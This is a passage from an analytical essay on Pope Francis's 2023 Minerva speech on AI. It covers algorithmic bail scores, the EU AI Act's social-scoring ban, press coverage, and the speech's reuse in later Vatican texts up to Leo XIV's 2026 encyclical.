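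Imai and colleagues ran a similar trial in Utah with 9,855 cases, where the judges were harsher than the score. In 52.7% of the cases they decided without seeing the score, they demanded cash bail although the score favoured release. This fell to 46.1% when they could see the score. The Utah judges worked only from files, while the Wisconsin judge held a hearing, but the two places differ in too many other ways to be sure that judges are kinder to people they meet.

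Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the whole literature and conclude that comparisons between judges and algorithms give mixed results, and that scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The reply to Francis therefore has some force, but less than the New York simulations suggested.

It also misses part of his point, because an accurate decision isn't necessarily merciful. Manchanda and colleagues examined a sample of the Texas decisions that no simple rule could explain, and traced all of them to mistakes in the records, charges in other counties, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. Such details give a judge a reason for compassion that a score can't reflect, but they can also count against the defendant. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, the judges who predicted misconduct better than the algorithm were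 less likely than other judges to release defendants with aggravating circumstances.

Francis's position is compatible with this evidence. He asked for caution about delegating decisions to algorithms, not for a ban, and said they must not "exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness" or the hope that people can change. That limit allows a judge to consult a score if the judge is free to reject it, as the Wisconsin judge did in about 30% of cases, but it rules out an automatic refusal with no human being to appeal to. The Utah trial suggests that a score can sometimes make judges more lenient, so judges' own decisions also call for caution.

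### Can anyone hold the companies accountable?

Francis asked whether any institution, national or international, can hold technology companies accountable for the social and cultural effects of their products. The European Union's AI Act is now a partial answer. The European Commission proposed the Act, including a ban on social scoring, in April 2021, almost two years before the speech, so the concerns shared by the speech and the Act are not evidence that Francis influenced it.

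Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or characteristics and treating them better or worse accordingly. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The legal text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5*, covers AI systems that rate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It forbids them if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A city could not, for example, refuse a man a council flat because an AI system had marked him down for unpaid library fines.

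The ban does not cover everything Francis worries about. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that banks may still score borrowers on relevant financial data if the results are not unjustified or disproportionate, so the woman who missed three rent payments would probably still get her low score.

Since the same date, the Act has also forbidden AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a law firm's summary, lists uses that remain legal, including predictions about places and systems that support a human assessment based on objective facts about criminal activity. In Francis's terms, the Act forbids courts and police to rely solely on an algorithm's judgement of a person's "makeup", but leaves them much more room to use the person's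 "prior behaviour". A score that draws on past convictions and leaves the decision to a judge would probably be legal.

The Act would class such a score as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality and human oversight. Those duties address the argument about bad data, and oversight at least makes mercy possible. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. The new date for this group of systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

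According to The Next Web, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July amendments also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

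European institutions can therefore hold companies accountable for particular practices and models. The Act doesn't hold any company responsible for a general increase in inequality, which Francis had just described when he asked his question. A law that did so would also be hard to write, since economists can't yet say how much of the inequality comes from technology, let alone from one company's products.

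## How the speech was received and reused

### Press coverage

Journalists emphasised different parts of the speech. Deborah Castellano Lubov, writing for Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, emphasised how much Francis valued the dialogue and its openness to religious values, according to an extract in the blog post *Act ethically and responsibly* (2023). Rome Reports ran a short item on the benefits of AI and the need to use it ethically, quoting only the dignity criterion.

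Both the blog post and the Rome Reports item describe a duty to *use* technology ethically, but Francis had placed the duty on "those developing these technologies". A viewer could easily have mistaken the speech for advice to people who use ChatGPT.

Catholic News Agency's *Pope Francis* (2023) is the fullest of these reports. It opens with human dignity and quotes most of the paragraph on algorithms. It mentions inequality but leaves out merit and the Tower of Babel. It also notes that in November 2020 Francis asked Catholics to pray that robotics and AI would always serve human beings. Catholic World Report (2023) carried the agency's story the same day, and Exaudi's *Dialogue is a road to peace-building* is the text of the speech under a new headline, so fewer outlets reported on the speech independently than published something about it.

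Most of the coverage seems to have come from Catholic outlets. The clear exception is ANSA, Italy's main news agency, which led with the remarks on merit that Catholic News Agency had ignored. It is unclear how many AI researchers or academics noticed the speech. Its later use is much easier to trace in Vatican documents, which show that Church officials found it useful but not whether it persuaded anyone else.

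### The World Day of Peace message

The first of these documents came from Francis himself. Popes publish a message each year for the World Day of Peace, which the Catholic Church observes on 1 January. For 2024, Francis (2023) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, addressed to heads of state, religious leaders and the general public. He signed it on 8 December 2023, less than nine months after the speech, and quoted the speech's six values, but in the surrounding text he was noticeably more wary than he had been in the speech.

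| Question | Minerva speech, March 2023 | Peace message, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI benefit humanity? | It "has the potential" to do so | "We cannot presume a priori" that it will |
| What does a good outcome depend on? | Developers' "constant and consistent commitment" to ethics | Whether "we" act responsibly and respect the six values |
| Can people rely on developers? | "It is reassuring" that many want technology to be ethical | It is not "sufficient simply to presume a commitment" |
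| Who should supervise them? | Francis welcomed international efforts at regulation | New or stronger oversight bodies, and a binding treaty |
| How does dignity count? | As the "key criterion" | With fraternity, as an "indisputable" criterion, before anyone uses the technology |

None of this contradicts the speech, in which Francis did not assume that AI would do good or that developers would behave well. He evidently regarded the message as a continuation of the speech, because he cites it in a footnote to the message's request for oversight bodies. However, the speech contains no such request. Francis comes closest when he welcomes regulation and asks whether any institution can hold technology companies accountable.

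The December message adds outside oversight to the remedy proposed in the March speech. If a company sells hiring software that it sincerely believes to be fair, its developers have shown the commitment that Francis asked for in March. Under the December message, somebody outside the company should also examine the software and protect the rights of the applicants it affects. This fills the largest gap in the speech, which named nobody to check whether developers kept their word.

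The message also assigns responsibility to more people. Francis argued that the effects of an AI system depend on its owners' interests and on where people use it, as well as on its design. The hospital that buys a system and the bank that sets the cut-off for a loan therefore share responsibility. When a duty falls on "we", each person can easily leave it to the others, but Francis was more specific in a passage on manipulation, where he called for producers, deployers and governments to have clear legal responsibility.

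Francis's plan for oversight lacks detail. He wanted the new bodies to examine ethical issues and protect people's rights, but he did not say whether they should be able to stop a product from going on sale. An ethics committee that can only publish opinions could examine the issues but would do little to protect people's rights.

Francis went further when he urged countries to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI, citing the technology's global scale. A country that forbids a system at home can do little about a company that runs it from abroad. But a treaty binds only the states that join, and those with the largest AI companies may have the most to lose by joining, a problem Francis did not discuss. He did ask that the poor and powerless have a voice in the debate over regulation, which partly answers the complaint that he had praised inclusive dialogue to a closed meeting.

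Francis also made the test of dignity firmer. Under the new wording, before a hospital installs ranking software, it has to ask whether the software respects its patients. He added that technologies that fail to improve life for all humanity and instead aggravate inequality and conflict "can never count as true progress". This is closer to a threshold than the speech's "to the extent that", but it still gives no way to weigh a benefit to one group against a harm to another.

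### The algorithm passage rewritten

Francis reused his warning about algorithms in the same message, without citing the speech. In March he had spoken broadly of "social and economic decision-making". Now he listed specific decisions: whether an applicant will repay a mortgage, whether someone suits a job, whether a convicted person will reoffend, and who should receive asylum or social assistance.

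The list settles a question the speech had left open by putting criminal justice and asylum beside loans and benefits. It also shows how much the cases differ. A family wrongly refused a mortgage stays in rented housing and can try another bank, while a person wrongly refused asylum may be sent back to prison or death. The message puts both under one heading without calling for a stricter rule for asylum.

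Its most useful addition is an argument about scale. Francis wrote that automated systems lack the levels of mediation that usually stand between a rule and a person, so errors multiply and, by a "domino effect", produce inequality across a society. For example, a database might wrongly record that a man defaulted on a loan. If twenty banks each had a loan officer make enquiries, some would probably discover the mistake, but if they all relied on the same software and that database, they would all refuse him.

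This argument holds even if the software is more accurate than a human, because a system that makes half as many mistakes as the average loan officer can still shut some people out of every bank at once. But an engineer who finds the fault can correct it for everybody in an afternoon, which nobody can do with the prejudices of twenty loan officers. The argument therefore supports appeals, outside checks and the use of more than one system, but not a preference for unaided human judgement.

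Francis made another new point, that algorithms offer "only statistical approximations" of the future, not guaranteed predictions. This is true but proves less than he seems to have wanted. Loan officers and judges can't guarantee their predictions either, and a bank needs only a fair estimate of the odds. The point works better against officials who treat a score as a fact about the person, such as by reading a 60% risk of reoffending as proof that a particular man will reoffend.

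Several sentences are recognisably those of the March speech with small changes:

- In the official English of the speech, "data alone" cannot measure a person's value. In the message, people must refuse to let anyone identify a person's uniqueness with "a set of data", the phrase that the Italian original of the speech had used.
- Compassion, mercy and forgiveness reappear in the same order, and algorithms must not "set aside" these values, where the speech had "exclude".
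- The hope that people can change becomes the possibility of a person's "leaving his or her past behind".
- The call for caution about delegating judgements is gone, and so is the sentence against using past behaviour to deny people opportunities.

The last change makes the passage less practical. A bank could act on the sentence about past behaviour, for instance by letting old missed payments expire, but it is harder to know what a bank should do to avoid eliminating the possibility of change. However, the message also mentions surveillance and "social credit systems" that rank citizens, a kind of scoring that the speech had only implied.

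### The two texts of 2024

Francis returned to AI twice in the first half of 2024. In January, in his yearly message on the media, he wrote that the word "intelligence" in the name "artificial intelligence" can mislead, and that people cannot seek wisdom of the heart from machines. Neither idea is in the Minerva speech, where he had used the term without comment. In the January message he also warned about convincing fake images and mentioned that he had been the subject of some.

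In June 2024, Francis spoke to G7 leaders at their summit in southern Italy. He distinguished a machine's technical choice among several possibilities from a human decision, which people make "in their hearts". He said that decision-making "must always be left to the human person". This is much stricter than his March 2023 advice to be cautious about delegating judgements.

Francis probably meant the rule for decisions that shape people's lives, because he warned in the same passage of a future without hope if people lost the ability to decide about themselves. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid software that blocks a stolen bank card within a second, since nobody has time to decide. One of his examples was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. Here he explicitly applied the Minerva speech's argument about hope to courts, objecting that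 a person is always developing and may surprise everyone by what he does, which a machine cannot take into account.

He also asked the G7 leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human intervention. In the peace message he had asked only for adequate human oversight of weapon systems, and in the Minerva speech he had not mentioned weapons.

### Antiqua et Nova

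The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence dated 28 January 2025, draws on the speech more heavily than any other document. The dicasteries for doctrine and for culture and education issued it jointly, with Francis's approval. Paul Tighe, one of its four signatories, had attended the Minerva Dialogues from the start.

At least seven of the note's footnotes cite the speech. One only repeats Francis's encouragement to keep technology centred on people. The others support rules on dignity, accountability, inequality, medicine and scoring, and several of these rules go further than the speech.

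Paragraph 42 contains the dignity criterion in full, with the added words "including in the social and economic spheres". The surrounding paragraphs clarify some of what Francis had left vague. People must judge an AI system's purpose, the means it uses and the view of the human person built into it. The criterion applies to owners, operators, regulators and users as well as developers. Nobody may violate human dignity for the sake of efficiency, an absolute limit that Francis's phrase "to the extent that" had seemed to leave out.

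On medicine, the Vatican set a stricter rule than the speech supports. Paragraph 74 reserves decisions about treatment to human beings and says that they "should never be delegated to AI", and its footnote cites both the speech and the G7 address. But in the speech Francis mentioned medicine only to praise its advances, and he advised only caution about delegating judgements. The G7 address supports the rule better.

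The next paragraph nearly addresses the case of twenty patients and ten intensive-care beds. Citing the speech again, it rejects the use of AI to decide who gets treatment "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency". It also quotes an earlier address by Francis against "penalizing the most fragile" when resources are short. A hospital that lets software allocate its beds would clearly break these rules. Doctors who decide for themselves, with predicted survival as one consideration, probably comply, since survival is a medical measure and need not predominate. The note thus rules out automatic triage, but doctors must still choose between saving more patients and protecting those least likely to survive.

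Paragraph 46 calls for laws that hold every company and institution accountable for its use of AI and for the consequences. The supporting footnote quotes the speech's six values, which did not include accountability. The Vatican has in effect restored the principle of responsibility, which was in the Rome Call but missing from the speech.

The treatment of inequality is weaker. Paragraph 52 of the doctrinal note repeats Francis's sentence that "evidence to date" suggests digital technologies have increased inequality. The phrase was nearly two years old by then, but the paragraph cites no studies or newer evidence. Its other footnote cites a 2002 Vatican document about the internet. In its own words, the Vatican wrote only that AI "could" worsen existing inequalities, which is easier to defend.

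Paragraph 94 reproduces the algorithm passage almost whole and uses it to criticise social scoring. It defines social scoring very broadly, as any use of AI to evaluate people by their behaviour, characteristics or history. That would include ordinary credit scores and the risk scores that American courts use. The European Union's ban, which took effect five days later, is much narrower. The Vatican repeated Francis's advice to "be cautious" but did not call for a ban.

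The quotation also begins one sentence late, leaving out the line about "data alone". The Vatican replaced that line with the one about "a set of data" from the peace message, which removes the misleading English wording, whether or not anyone intended this.

The table compares the subjects that the three main texts cover.

| Subject | Minerva speech | Peace message | *Antiqua et Nova* |
|---|---|---|---|
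| Developers' duty | Condition for a good outcome | Not enough without oversight | Shared with owners, operators, regulators and users |
| Inequality | Digital technologies have increased it | AI may enrich a few and impoverish many | Repeats the speech; adds the power of a few companies |
| Algorithmic judgement | Caution | Mortgages, jobs, reoffending, asylum, benefits | Caution about social scoring; no delegation of medical decisions |
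| Generative AI | Absent | False but plausible text, disinformation | Also deepfakes, chatbots as companions, schoolwork |
| Weapons | Absent | Human oversight | Repeats Francis's call for a ban on autonomous weapons |
| Treaty | Absent, though regulation is welcome | Binding treaty | Regulation, but no call for a treaty |
| Existential risk | Absent | A passing reference to technology and human survival | Serious attention, but misuse is more pressing |

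The fullest discussion of existential risk, the danger that AI could threaten humanity's survival, is in the section on war in *Antiqua et Nova*. The Vatican reasoned that it is a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines that destroy on a large scale, but judged malicious people the more immediate danger. Many researchers who worry about extinction instead fear that people will lose control of very capable systems that nobody built as weapons. The note touches on this fear in paragraph 45, which warns that control may diminish as systems learn more independently, but it doesn't connect this warning to the passage on war.

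It is odd that the note doesn't mention a treaty, since Francis had asked for one so recently in his peace message, which the note quotes many times. The most likely explanation is that the Vatican wrote the note mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, who don't negotiate treaties, whereas the peace message was addressed to governments.

### Magnifica Humanitas

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, took up AI in an encyclical, which ranks higher than an address. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. It was published on 25 May 2026, but Leo XIV signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on industry and labour that began modern Catholic social teaching.

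The date was apt and probably deliberate. According to The Pillar's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), Leo had said that he chose his name mainly because Leo XIII had confronted the first industrial revolution. He saw AI as part of another, with new challenges for "human dignity, justice, and labor". Francis also discussed dignity and justice in the Minerva speech, but said almost nothing about labour. The only worker he mentioned was the man who falls from the Tower of Babel, and he did not ask how AI would affect jobs, though he discussed this in the peace message.

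The speech has a minor place in the encyclical. Leo quoted it in note 125 but left it out of note 123, which lists the main earlier texts on AI. That seems fair, because by 2026 the peace message and *Antiqua et Nova* had taken up most of its content and developed it at greater length, so readers looking for the Church's position on AI no longer needed to start with the speech.

Even a brief quotation in an encyclical raises the standing of the words quoted. An online commentary on the encyclical, also called *Magnifica Humanitas*, describes the move from a document by two Vatican departments to a papal encyclical as a leap in authority. That added authority applies only to what Leo quoted and how he used it, not to the rest of the speech. The algorithm passage had already gained authority because Francis repeated its substance in the peace message and then approved a doctrinal note that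 quoted it at length. By the Second Vatican Council's tests, Catholics had more reason to take the passage seriously in 2025 than when Francis first said it.

Leo's use of the Tower of Babel is weaker evidence of the speech's influence. Preachers, including Francis, had long used the story, so Leo could have taken it from many sources or directly from Genesis.
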